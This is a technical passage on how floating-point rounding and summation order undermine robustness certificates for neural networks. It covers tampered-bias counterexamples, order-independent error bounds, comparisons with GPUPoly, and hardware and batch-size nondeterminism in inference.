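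Exact arithmetic inside the verifier removes this kind of error. The Lipschitz-based certifier mentioned earlier computes in exact fractions. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) built it and proved it correct with Dafny, a software verification tool, in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. An earlier, unverified certifier rounded the Lipschitz constant of a network with weights near 10⁻³⁸ down to 0, so it certified every output at every radius.

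Their certifier uses the spectral norm ‖W‖ of each layer's weight matrix to bound how much that layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. It multiplies the norms of all layers but the last, then multiplies the result by the length of w_i − w_j, where w_i and w_j are the rows of the last matrix that produce the scores of classes i and j. The product is L in the usual check for that pair of classes, margin > L·ε. On MNIST with ε = 0.3 (Euclidean distance), 95.74% of test images pass. Direct attacks succeeded on enough of the rest that at most another 1.72% of test images could be robust.

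### Counterexamples to an exact certifier

This certifier is a good test of the argument from slack because its own arithmetic cannot cause a false certificate and its Lipschitz constant is usually larger than the margin's actual rate of change. Murray looked for false certificates in two ways.

In the first search, both the input and the radius could vary. The search starts from a test image and finds a nearby point of another class. It then bisects the line between them until it has two points on opposite sides of the float32 network's decision boundary and the certifier declares one of them robust at a radius that includes the other. Finally, it moves the certified point outwards as far as it can. The search produced 30 counterexamples for each of three ordinary image classifiers, and an independent check in exact fractions confirmed all of them. The float32 radii were between about 4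 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

These radii are tiny because slack shrinks with the radius and rounding error does not. Suppose that L is 2 but the real-valued margin falls at a rate of at most 1. An input that barely passes has margin 2ε, and its margin stays at least ε over the whole ball, which leaves slack of ε. At ε = 0.3, the slack is far more than the rounding error in most networks, but at ε = 10⁻⁷, rounding error can easily exceed it. Robustness at such small radii has little practical use, and 8-bit pixels cannot represent such small changes.

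The second search used the usual certification radii for these models, which are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. For each certified test image, it ran a standard attack, rounded every candidate to 8-bit pixel values and checked the float32 network's answer. It found no counterexamples. The search is incomplete, so this does not prove that the certificates hold, but it is the best evidence so far for the argument from slack on ordinary models.

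Murray then added a bias of 10⁶ to each of the 128 neurons in the last hidden layer of the MNIST model, and set the output biases to cancel its effect. Over the reals, the large bias only keeps those ReLUs always active. In float32 it loses information, because numbers near 10⁶ are 1/16 apart and every activation is rounded to a multiple of 1/16. The biases are 3 million for Fashion MNIST and 4 million for CIFAR-10, where float32 numbers are 1/4 apart.

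At the standard radii, the second search found counterexamples for 24 of the 9,549 certified MNIST images, 204 certified Fashion MNIST images and 370 certified CIFAR-10 images. In each case, both the certified image and the misclassified one are ordinary 8-bit images. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

The certifier's check cannot distinguish the altered models from ordinary ones, as it uses only the output scores and L. Biases do not affect L, since adding the same number to two activations leaves their difference unchanged. Nothing in the check depends on how large the numbers inside the network became before they cancelled. (The machine-checked theorem by Tobler and colleagues covers only networks without biases, but they say that extending it would be straightforward, and the extended theorem would have the same gap.)

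The argument from slack therefore seems to hold at ordinary radii for normally trained networks, but it fails for networks that somebody has tampered with. A user who downloads a network usually doesn't know whether it has been tampered with.

### A certificate that pays for rounding

The repair is to compute a bound on E and subtract it from the margin. Let m(x) be the real-valued margin between the predicted class and one competitor, and m̂(x) the difference of the scores that the float32 network computes. One would like to repeat the Lipschitz argument for m̂ directly, but the float32 function jumps, so it has no useful Lipschitz constant. Murray instead goes from floating point to the reals and back. For every representable x′ within ε of x,

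m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball
 ≥ m(x) − L·ε − E_ball
 ≥ m̂(x) − E_ctr − L·ε − E_ball.

The first step replaces the computed margin at x′ with the real-valued one. It costs E_ball, a bound on the difference between the two that holds everywhere in the ball. The second step is the usual Lipschitz argument over the reals. The third returns to the computed margin at the centre x, which is the only one the certifier can observe, and costs E_ctr, a bound on the difference at x. The certificate requires the last line to be positive for every competing class:

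m̂(x) − L·ε − (E_ctr + E_ball) > 0.

If the computed margin is 1, L is 2 and ε is 0.3, the margin exceeds Lε by 0.4, so the certificate holds if the two bounds add up to less than 0.4. Any input that passes this check also passes the exact check over the reals, so requiring floating-point soundness can only remove certificates.

### Bounding the deviation

The two bounds come from following the rounding error through the network one layer at a time. The certifier keeps two numbers per layer: r_ℓ, a limit on the length of the real-valued activation vector, and D_ℓ, a limit on the distance between that vector and the computed one. For a ReLU network they start from r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε and D₀ = 0, because a representable input has no error yet. Then

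r_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖·r_{ℓ−1} + ‖b_ℓ‖,

D_ℓ = (‖W_ℓ‖ + γ_{n+1}‖|W_ℓ|‖)·D_{ℓ−1} + γ_{n+1}‖|W_ℓ|‖·r_{ℓ−1} + u‖b_ℓ‖ + (a minute term for subnormals).

Here n is the number of inputs to the layer, and |W_ℓ| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The index is n + 1 because adding the bias requires one more rounding. The first term of D_ℓ is the error from earlier layers, which this layer can amplify like any other difference between two input vectors. The second is the rounding error this layer adds, which grows with the size of the activations. It uses |W_ℓ| because positive and negative products can cancel without their rounding errors cancelling.

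The last layer needs a bound on the margin, not on a vector. With i the predicted class, j its competitor and D and r the limits from the layer before,

E = (‖w_i − w_j‖ + γ_{n+1}‖|w_i| + |w_j|‖)·D + γ_{n+1}‖|w_i| + |w_j|‖·r + u(|b_i| + |b_j|),

again plus a minute term. Starting from r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε gives E_ball, and starting from r₀ = ‖x‖ gives E_ctr.

In the running example, the weights are 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ and the inputs are all 1, so the row has length about 2²⁴ × 1.41 and the input has length about 1.73. There is one layer, so D = 0. With γ₄ ≈ 4 × 2⁻²⁴, the bound is E ≈ 4 × 1.41 × 1.73 ≈ 9.8. This exceeds the exact margin of 1, so the certificate fails even at radius zero, which is correct because some kernels return 0. The actual error is at most 1, so the bound is about ten times too large.

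The altered MNIST model fails for the same reason. The bias of 10⁶ on each of 128 neurons adds about 1.1 × 10⁷ to r in the last hidden layer. With γ₁₂₉ ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, the second term of E is about 87 times the length of |w_i| + |w_j|, and the check subtracts that term twice.

All of this assumes that no number overflows, since the rounding formula fails if one does. A dot product is safe if the sum of the absolute values of its products, plus the rounding error, stays below F_max, the largest finite float32 number. The certifier therefore requires, for every row w of W_ℓ,

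‖w‖·(r_{ℓ−1} + D_{ℓ−1})·(1 + γ_n) + max|b_ℓ| + (a minute term) < F_max.

The sum r + D appears because the layer receives the computed activations, not the exact ones. The overflow check for each layer needs only D from the layer before, so the argument is not circular, even though D is valid only if nothing overflows. Both calculations can be done layer by layer, starting with D₀ = 0 for the input. Every model that Murray tested passed the check comfortably in float32.

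### What the theorem assumes

Every basic operation must round to nearest with relative error at most u, apart from the absolute error that subnormals cause. The bound holds for any order of additions. It can also cover directed rounding modes if 2u replaces u. Weights and biases must be finite float32 numbers, and the guarantee covers only float32 inputs.

Activation functions must not round. ReLU, the absolute value and "hard" tanh (which clips its input to between −1 and 1) meet this condition because they return their input, its negative or a constant, but sigmoid and ordinary tanh do not. The last layer must have no activation. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and batch normalisation that has not been folded into the weights would each add a rounding step that the theorem does not cover. Murray expects each to add just one term. Convolutions are linear,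 so the theorem probably already covers them, but the experiments use only fully connected layers.

The machine-checked proofs, written in the proof assistant Rocq, cover rounding to nearest with sums computed from left to right. They do not cover directed rounding or processors that flush subnormals to zero. Murray found that TensorFlow flushes subnormals in float32 and offers no supported way to turn this off, and therefore ran the models in NumPy. The certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of Python and has no machine-checked proof. On the three image models, its real-arithmetic part exactly reproduces the output of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier.

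### The price in certificates

The new certifier rejects all the counterexamples from both searches. It certifies nothing on the altered models at the standard radii, so on MNIST it also loses 9,525 certificates that nobody has refuted.

For ordinary models, requiring the proof to hold in float32 usually means certifying only slightly fewer inputs. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified in float32. HIGGS is a dataset of particle physics measurements, and the two EMNIST models classify handwritten letters and digits.

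| Model | Real arithmetic | Worst-case bounds | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, width 1,024 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The last column relies on the certifier being able to run the network in any format before deployment. The certifier runs it on x in both float32 and float64 and measures the distance between the two activation vectors in the last hidden layer. The recurrence for D, with u = 2⁻⁵³, gives a small bound on the distance between the float64 vector and the real-valued one. By the triangle inequality, the float32 error at x is at most the measured distance plus this small bound. This total is usually far tighter than the worst-case bound.

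A measurement at x cannot cover the whole ball, but the float64 run also gives the actual lengths of the activation vectors at x. Adding the furthest that any x′ in the ball could move each vector gives smaller values of r, which reduce E_ball. On CIFAR-10, measuring the error at the centre raises the certified rate from 18.90% to 30.14%, and the smaller values of r raise it to 32.95%.

CIFAR-10's large loss comes from its inputs rather than its architecture, since the 62-class EMNIST model has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.16 percentage points. Rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while L·ε, which the real-valued check already subtracts, grows with the radius. The average CIFAR-10 input is 207 times as long as its radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. As a result, the average allowance for rounding is 1.09 times L·ε on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times on EMNIST.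 Width also matters, but less. When the HIGGS network grows from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the loss rises from 0.42 to 5.93 points, of which the measurements recover about four fifths.

The 27% of CIFAR-10 test images that lost their certificates have no proof for float32, but most of those certificates may well be true there, because the bounds combine the worst case at every layer. No search has found a false certificate on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model at its standard radius.

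The number format makes the largest difference. In float64 the new certifier accepts the same inputs as the real-valued one on every model, so all of those certificates would carry over if the networks ran in float64. In float16 it certifies nothing. With u = 2⁻¹¹, γ₇₈₄ is about 0.47, so the analysis must allow for errors of almost half in the first-layer weights. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so n·u is 1.5 and the certifier does not run.

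The computation is fast enough to be practical, taking between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. The norms of the weight matrices are computed only once per model, but with exact fractions this took tens of hours for CIFAR-10. Murray cut it to 19.5 seconds by doing the slowest part in float64 and adding a proved bound on the rounding errors. The method repeatedly replaces a matrix A with AᵀA, which squares its norm each time. After 12 rounds, it computes a simple overestimate of the resulting norm and takes 12 successive square roots, which undo the squaring and reduce the excess to less than 0.1% of the true norm.

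### Comparison with GPUPoly

Murray knows of only one other public verifier, GPUPoly, that is sound for floating-point execution and can handle networks of this size. Its float32 version proves almost nothing on four of the five image models, because the analysis runs in float32 and rounding outwards at every step widens the bounds until they are useless.

To separate this handicap from the effect of covering the network's own rounding, Murray built a modified version of GPUPoly that analyses in float64 and allows for float32 rounding in products but not in additions. Omitting the additions makes the analysis too lenient to be sound for float32, so the comparison favours GPUPoly. The table gives the percentage of test images that are both certified and correctly classified. The figures in the Lipschitz-based certifier's float32 column are measurements.

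| Model | Lipschitz, reals | Lipschitz, float32 | GPUPoly, reals | GPUPoly, lenient float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly is more precise than the Lipschitz-based certifier over the reals but much weaker in float32. GPUPoly traces each output back through the layers as a formula in the inputs, and widens every product to allow for rounding. Those allowances grow with the depth and width of the network. The Lipschitz-based certifier subtracts a single allowance from the final margin, and that allowance grows only with the norms of the layers.

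GPUPoly limits the change in each pixel rather than the Euclidean distance, so Murray tested it on a box that fits inside the ball, which made its task easier in this comparison. But all the models were trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which suits the Lipschitz-based method. Without such training, L·ε would often exceed the margin even before accounting for rounding error.

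## Proofs for one order of operations and for every order

A proof about a float32 network may cover only one of the orders in which the network can add its numbers. Murray's certificate covers them all, because its error bound holds for any order. Many other verifiers propagate intervals through the network and add each neuron's terms in their own order. Szász and colleagues studied what such intervals guarantee when the deployed network adds in a different order. They claim that no state-of-the-art verifier they know of achieves practical soundness, meaning soundness for every output the deployed network can produce, and argue that achieving it is significantly harder computationally.

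### Intervals along one order

Their proofs concern interval arithmetic with outward rounding, where the verifier widens the interval at every addition and follows some summation order.

Rounding outwards can only widen the interval, so the final interval contains the real-valued sum whichever order the verifier uses. Different orders can produce different intervals, but the method is sound for the real-valued network with any of them.

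The interval also contains the network's computed sum, provided that the network adds in the same order and format, because rounding preserves order.

A float32 analysis also covers a float64 run with the same order of operations, but the reverse is not true. For example, when 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is evaluated from left to right, the float64 analysis gives the interval [1, 1], but the float32 network computes 0.

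If the network adds in a different order from the verifier, the verifier's interval can miss the network's output, because the network then computes intermediate sums that the verifier never bounded. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) gives a three-term example in float64. If the verifier adds 1 + 1 first and then 2⁵³, no rounding occurs, so its interval is the single number 2⁵³ + 2. A network that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones separately loses both to rounding and returns 2⁵³.

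A longer sum makes the gap much larger. One example is the float32 sum of 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. In that order, every step is exact, and the running total goes from 512 to 2²⁴ + 512 and back to 512. If 2²⁴ comes first, adding each 1 produces a tie that rounds back to 2²⁴, so subtracting 2²⁴ at the end gives 0.

Other orders give other results:

| Order of addition | Float32 result | Outward-rounded interval |
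|---|---|---|
| The ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ | 512 | [512, 512] |
| 2²⁴, then the ones, then −2²⁴ | 0 | [0, 1024] |
| 511 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴, then the last 1 | 513 | [511, 513] |
| 2²⁴, then the ones in 170 groups of three and one pair, then −2²⁴ | 682 | [342, 682] |

The last row exceeds the exact sum because 2²⁴ + 3 is a tie that rounds up to 2²⁴ + 4. Each group of three ones therefore adds 4 to the total. No order gives a result below 0 or above 682.

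As the two proofs guarantee, every interval in the table contains the exact sum, 512, and the result of adding in its own order. Only [0, 1024] contains the results of all four orders. A verifier that adds in the written order gets the narrowest interval possible, which doesn't show that rounding could affect the sum.

The same sum casts doubt on the stronger claim that GPUPoly covers every order of execution. Murray, who examined GPUPoly's source code, takes this claim as given. GPUPoly widens each product by one floating-point step in each direction but makes no allowance for the additions. For the 512 ones in the written order, with float32 arithmetic and all inputs fixed, this rule gives the interval [508, 517], which contains neither 0 nor 682. If GPUPoly added 2²⁴ first, its interval would be wide enough, so its soundness for this sum depends on the order it uses. Widening the products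 therefore does not, in general, bound the effect of reordering.

### Sorting the terms

Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the terms does not, in general, find the smallest and largest results that different orders of addition can give. For the 512 ones, adding the terms from largest to smallest gives the true minimum of 0, but adding them from smallest to largest gives 512, while the maximum is 682. Sorting by absolute value gives 512 in both directions.

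Sorting can also miss both the smallest and the largest results that any order can give. For example, the eight terms 2²⁴, three ones, three minus ones and −2²⁴ have an exact sum of 0. Adding them in float32 from largest to smallest gives −3, because the three ones are lost to rounding but the three minus ones are kept, since float32 numbers just below 2²⁴ are 1 apart. Adding them from smallest to largest loses the minus ones instead and gives 3. Sorting by absolute value gives 0.

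But consider the order

1, 1, 1, 2²⁴, −1, −1, −1, −2²⁴.

The fourth step rounds 2²⁴ + 3 up to 2²⁴ + 4. Subtracting 1 gives 2²⁴ + 3 again, a tie that rounds back up to 2²⁴ + 4, so the −1 terms have no effect and the result is 4. Reversing every sign gives an order with the result −4.

Even with outward rounding, neither sorted order gives an interval that covers both −4 and 4 in this example. Interval arithmetic gives [−3, 6] from largest to smallest, which misses −4, and [−6, 3] from smallest to largest, which misses 4. A verifier could take the union of the two intervals, which would cover both values here, but this approach would need a proof for sums in general, and the theorem about one order does not provide that proof.

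### The search for the worst order

Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. If they are right and P ≠ NP, no algorithm can efficiently compute the exact range of outputs for every sum.

The related problem of finding the most accurate order, instead of the worst one, is known to be NP-hard. Kao and Wang study it in *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors*. They estimate the error of an order by adding up the absolute values of all its intermediate sums, including the final sum, and multiplying the total by the unit roundoff, because each addition can introduce a rounding error proportional to its result. They ignore the much smaller effect of rounding errors on later rounding errors.

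If all terms have the same sign, the best order is easy to find with Huffman coding, an algorithm from data compression that repeatedly adds the two smallest remaining numbers. With mixed signs, a good order has to keep the intermediate sums small by cancelling terms against each other, and choosing which terms to cancel is a hard matching problem.

Kao and Wang prove this using the 3-PARTITION problem, which asks whether 3m positive integers can be split into m groups of three with the same total. Each integer lies strictly between a quarter and a half of that total. The proof first adds the same very large number to each integer, so that the integers are all nearly equal and each group must now total L. It then appends m copies of a small positive number h and m copies of −(L + h) to the list.

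The cheapest way to sum this list attaches three of the integers to each negative number. If a group a₁, a₂, a₃ totals exactly L, then

((a₁ + a₂) − (L + h)) + a₃ = −h,

and adding one of the copies of h brings the result to 0. If every group works, the absolute values of all the intermediate sums add up to m(L + 2h). If the puzzle has no solution, some group leaves a remainder that h does not cancel, and the total is higher. An efficient method for finding the best order would therefore solve the puzzle too.

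Kao and Wang's theorem makes the conjecture by Szász and colleagues plausible but does not prove it. Both problems require choosing which terms of opposite sign to combine. However, the theorem concerns minimising an error estimate, while a verifier must find the largest or smallest number that the rounded additions can return. An order with a large estimate may have no error, because its steps are exact or its errors cancel.

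Kao and Wang also show that a useful approximation is possible despite the problem's hardness. Their algorithm pairs off positive and negative terms, then adds the results in a balanced tree. For n terms, its worst-case error is at most 2(⌈log₂(n − 1)⌉ + 1) times the minimum, or 22 times for 514 terms. After sorting, it runs in time proportional to n. A verifier can likewise use an approximate range, as long as it contains the exact range.

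### Networks that change with their environment

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues built four classifiers whose predictions depended on the computed values of such sums. One was sensitive to the number format, and the other three to different features of the summation order.

With the same weights and test images, the classifier could score either 98.11% or 0.11%. Changing only the precision, the software library, the processor or the batch size could be enough to switch between the two scores. Someone who evaluated the classifier only in an environment where it scored 98.11% would have no reason to expect that moving it to another machine, or processing more images at once, would make nearly every answer wrong.

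The classifier with the 512 ones scored 98.11% in every environment that Szász and colleagues tried. Only the other two order-dependent classifiers changed their accuracy with the environment. Float32 arithmetic can produce the result 0, but none of the tested systems added the terms in an order that triggered the change.

All ten verifier configurations missed the problem in the precision-dependent classifier and in the hardest order-dependent one, which contains the 512 ones. In the precision case, the executed network's answers do change, so a certificate that does not account for the change is false for a system that someone actually ran. In the case of the 512 ones, the certificate is false only if the deployment environment permits an order that none of the tests produced. But the verifiers did not check or state that the environment was restricted to the tested orders, so they had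 no basis for excluding the others.

The experiments show that a network's supplier can make a certificate depend on an environment the verifier did not examine, but they do not measure how often this happens by accident. Szász and colleagues designed the sums to be sensitive to rounding, and there is no particular reason to expect a normally trained network to contain 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ beside terms of size 1.

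### A bound that holds for every order

The classical rounding-error bound does not depend on the order, because each of the n terms passes through at most n − 1 additions before it reaches the result. Every addition multiplies what passes through it by a factor 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u. The computed sum therefore equals

x₁(1 + θ₁) + x₂(1 + θ₂) + … + xₙ(1 + θₙ), with |θᵢ| ≤ (1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1.

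The order determines how many factors each term collects, but never allows more than n − 1. When nu is small, the error is therefore at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

*TAO* (2025), a paper on checking the execution of floating-point neural networks, derives a slightly looser version of this bound for left-to-right sums. Hallman and Ipsen's *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation* (2022) proves a version for any order. For dot products, Jeannerod and Rump's *Improved Error Bounds for Inner Products in Floating-Point Arithmetic* shows that the factor can be exactly nu, with no restriction on n, assuming rounding to nearest and no overflow or underflow. In float32 these versions are almost identical. In float16, the factor for a dot product of 784 terms is about 0.38 under Jeannerod and Rump's bound and 0.47 under the formula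 that Murray uses.

For the 512 ones, there are 514 terms and their absolute values add up to 2²⁵ + 512. The bound is

513 × 2⁻²⁴ × (2²⁵ + 512) ≈ 1,026.

Whatever the order, the computed sum must therefore lie between about −514 and 1,538, an interval that includes both 0 and 682. The verifier needs only the number of terms and their absolute values, and does not have to search for the order that returns 0.

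The same idea works for a whole network. For each neuron, the verifier first computes an interval for the real-valued dot product, rounding outwards to cover its own errors. It then widens the interval by nu times the largest possible sum of the products' absolute values, plus small terms for the bias and subnormals. ReLU does not round, so the verifier can apply it directly to the ends of the interval. Repeating this for each layer gives an interval that contains the network's output for every order of operations, as long as nothing overflows. The extra work is roughly one more pass through the weights.

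The counterexamples of Szász and colleagues show that the verifiers that missed them are unsound, and their propositions show that a verifier cannot follow one order and assume that the result covers the others. Neither these results nor a proof of their conjecture would show that soundness is impossible when the order is unknown. NP-hardness would make the exact range difficult to compute, but a sound verifier only needs a range that contains the exact one. It can return "unknown" when that range is too wide to prove the property.

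### What the wider interval costs

For an ordinary neuron, the allowance may be very small. If the absolute values of 784 products add up to 20, the dot-product bound in float32 is about 0.001. The allowance becomes large relative to the sum when large terms nearly cancel.

In the example with 512 ones, the sum is greater than 500 in the written order. The order-independent interval, from −514 to 1,538, cannot prove this, which is correct because another order gives 0. But the interval is also too wide to prove that the sum is between 0 and 700, which is true for every order. It is about three times as wide as the true range.

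Hallman and Ipsen give a sharper bound. Apart from a factor very close to 1, the error is at most u times the sum of the absolute values of the intermediate sums. Using this bound normally requires knowing the order of the additions, but here it doesn't, because the two large terms have opposite signs and so no intermediate sum can exceed 2²⁴ + 512 in absolute value. There are 513 additions, and the last one has the exact result 512. The error is therefore at most just over 512 for every order, which puts the computed sum between about −0.03 and 1,024.03.

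This halves the width of the classical interval and almost reaches the true minimum. It also works for other lists, because an intermediate sum is never larger in absolute value than the total of the positive terms or the total of the negative terms, whichever is larger in absolute value. When the two totals are about equal in size, using the larger one instead of the sum of all absolute values nearly halves the allowance. A verifier can compute both totals in a single pass.

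Partial knowledge of the order helps much more. Hallman and Ipsen's version of the classical bound replaces n − 1 with the height of the summation tree, which is the largest number of additions that any one term passes through. A left-to-right sum of 514 terms has height 513, but a balanced pairwise sum has height 10. If the deployed kernel is known to use a tree of height 10, the allowance for the 512 ones falls from 1,026 to about 20. The result then lies between about 492 and 532, so neither 0 nor 682 can occur. This holds wherever each term is placed in the tree.

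Statistical bounds can be smaller still, but they hold only with high probability. *TAO* and Hallman and Ipsen both derive bounds of this kind. Hallman and Ipsen treat each rounding error as a random variable whose mean is zero even when the earlier errors are known. Positive and negative errors then tend to cancel, so the bound grows with the square root of the tree's height instead of the height.

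With 2²⁴ first, adding the 512 ones violates this assumption as badly as possible, because each rounding error is −1 and none cancel. Hallman and Ipsen's formula, if applied anyway with a failure probability of about two in a million, gives an error bound of about 122. The actual error is 512 on every run, since ordinary rounding is deterministic. Such a bound may describe typical rounding in a trained network well, but a certificate that must hold for deliberately chosen weights and inputs cannot rely on it.

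Szász's group may soon publish a more precise method. In slides dated February 2026, Szász announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that use a new algorithm to handle non-associative addition. According to the slides, only these verifiers can bound the group's planted sums, and the work is being prepared for publication. The slides give neither the algorithm nor any measurements, and no paper on either verifier appears to have come out by early December 2026. The classical bound already covers the hidden 0, so covering it would not be much of an advance. It would be harder for the new verifiers to get closer to the true range of 0 to 682 and still prove useful properties of large networks.

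### Arithmetic outside the bound

"Every order" means every way of arranging ordinary floating-point additions in one known format. The constant u = 2⁻²⁴ applies to float32 with rounding to nearest and does not cover a kernel that first converts its inputs to a 16-bit format. If several formats are possible, the verifier can use the largest unit roundoff among them, but it must also account for rounding the inputs and weights. Hallman and Ipsen extend their analysis to sums that use different precisions at different steps, but this requires knowing the precision of each addition.

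The bound also requires that no intermediate result overflows in any order. The overflow check in Murray's certifier ensures this by limiting the sum of the absolute values.

The usual dot-product bound still holds for fused multiply-add, which only removes a rounding step. Winograd convolution needs a separate error analysis because it multiplies combinations of the inputs by combinations of the weights, so its result is not a reordered sum of the original products.

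Tensor cores also depart from the assumptions, because they add several products and a running total before rounding. On the A100 processor, one operation adds eight products of 16-bit numbers, according to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025). Before a tensor core adds the terms, it shifts them to line up with the largest one, and it may cut off the bits that no longer fit. Solver-generated tests in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) indicate that the order of the terms within one operation does not affect the result.

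Order independence does not make the result more accurate. According to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, the older V100 processor keeps 23 fractional bits when it aligns the terms. Suppose its running total is 2²⁴ and it adds four products, each equal to 1.5. The exact sum is 2²⁴ + 6. When the terms are aligned to 2²⁴, the last bit kept is worth 2, so truncation turns each 1.5 into 0. The result is 2²⁴, an error of 6, while the classical float32 bound for five terms allows only about 4.

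The bound fails here because the hardware can lose almost a full unit from each small term, while rounding to nearest loses at most half a unit per addition. Doubling u would raise the allowance to about 8, which is enough for this example, but a certificate needs a proof that covers every input and every block of terms. Murray notes that error analyses of this kind of accumulation already exist and leaves their use in certification to future work.

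## Knowing and fixing the arithmetic that runs

A verifier can use the tighter error bound for a known summation tree only if someone determines how the deployed kernel adds and keeps that method fixed, neither of which is easy by default.

### Why platforms disagree

*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives the example of an image that lies almost exactly between two classes. Two Intel processors output "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, while an AMD processor outputs "Coat" with 0.49999996. For a second image, all three output "Shirt", and their confidences differ only in the eighth decimal place.

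Their main experiment ran fixed image classifiers on fixed inputs, using one version of TensorFlow on 75 hardware configurations. A single input produced up to 26 different output vectors. The 64 configurations without a graphics processor produced 3 to 16, depending on the model, but each configuration gave the same result on every run. The 11 with a graphics processor produced 8 to 10, and 39 of their 99 results varied from run to run.

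Schlögl and colleagues traced the differences on ordinary processors to vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. Wider instructions split a sum into more running totals, and some also fuse multiplication with addition. Nine types of dual-core processor fell into five groups, with identical outputs within each group, and the groups matched the vector instructions each type supports.

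The number of cores also matters. With 16 cores there were only three groups, because each core's share of the work had become too small for the widest instructions. Moving a network to a machine with more cores but the same type of processor can therefore change its outputs.

On graphics processors, the main cause of differing outputs was the choice of convolution algorithm. Before the first inference, the framework times each available algorithm once on random data and keeps the fastest. A busy data bus can change which algorithm is fastest. In 33 sessions on one NVIDIA P100, the same model used six different sequences of algorithms and gave four different outputs. TensorFlow has a setting that always takes the first available algorithm instead, but different processors support different algorithms, so their outputs can still differ.

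These deviations rarely changed the label of a natural image, which fits the argument from slack. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) describes the same pattern for medical images, where a deviation is harmless as long as the margin is large. But anyone can search for inputs in the narrow gap between two platforms' decision boundaries, as Schlögl and colleagues had in earlier work.

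Some programs also add numbers in whatever order parallel threads finish, so the summation order is not fixed even for one program on one machine. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) identifies such sums as among the largest sources of variability in PyTorch on graphics processors. Graph neural networks use them heavily.

### Batch size and language models

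Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, argues that, contrary to a common assumption, unpredictable thread timing is not why language models give varying answers when they always pick the most probable next token. Running a language model usually involves no sums whose order depends on timing, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave identical bits every time.

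The cause is the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. Kernels split their sums differently for small and large batches. One test multiplied the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, once alone and once together with 2,047 other rows. The two results differed by up to about 1,669. In each of these sums, the absolute values of the products add up to about two billion, so the classical bound allows a rounding error of roughly 500,000, which is more than enough to explain the difference.

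A server can therefore be deterministic while its users see random variation. The same set of requests always gets the same answers, but no user controls what other people send. For claim E, the set of permitted recipes must include the summation orders for every batch size the server might use.

Language models amplify small differences because each token they produce becomes part of the next input. Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion parameters to write about Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens" and 8 as "New York City".

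Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a reasoning model's answers also changed with the number and type of graphics processors. The model ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant bits. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model in which such changes moved accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

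### Recovering the order by testing

Library makers seldom document their summation orders, but testing can reveal them. One test is to sum ones together with two huge terms that cancel, as Szász and colleagues did to build misleading classifiers. Xie, Gao and colleagues built a tool called FPRev on this idea in *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (2024).

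FPRev fills the input with ones, then replaces one entry with a huge number M (2¹²⁷ in float32) and another with −M. Rounding erases every 1 that the kernel adds to M or −M before the two cancel, so the result is the number of ones added afterwards.

One test sums four terms, M, 1, −M and 1, with M so large that adding 1 to M or −M leaves it unchanged after rounding. A kernel that works from left to right computes ((M + 1) − M) + 1 = 1, and a kernel that adds in pairs computes (M + 1) + (−M + 1) = 0. Subtracting the result from the number of terms gives the number of terms in the smallest subtree that contains both M and −M, which is 3 in the first case and 4 in the second. Repeating the test with M and −M at every pair of positions determines the whole summation tree. For 784 terms that takes 306,936 runs, but the full version of FPRev skips many of them.

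Xie and colleagues found that NumPy's summation used the same order on all the CPUs they tested, and PyTorch's did so on all the GPUs. The order in matrix products varied with the hardware, because both libraries pass them to other software that adapts to it. A verifier built to match NumPy's summation order therefore won't necessarily match its matrix products, where most of a network's arithmetic takes place.

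The method assumes that the order of addition is fixed and does not depend on the numbers being added, so it can't describe kernels whose order depends on thread timing. It also finds the order for only one input length at a time. If an autotuner later picks another kernel, the order found earlier no longer applies.

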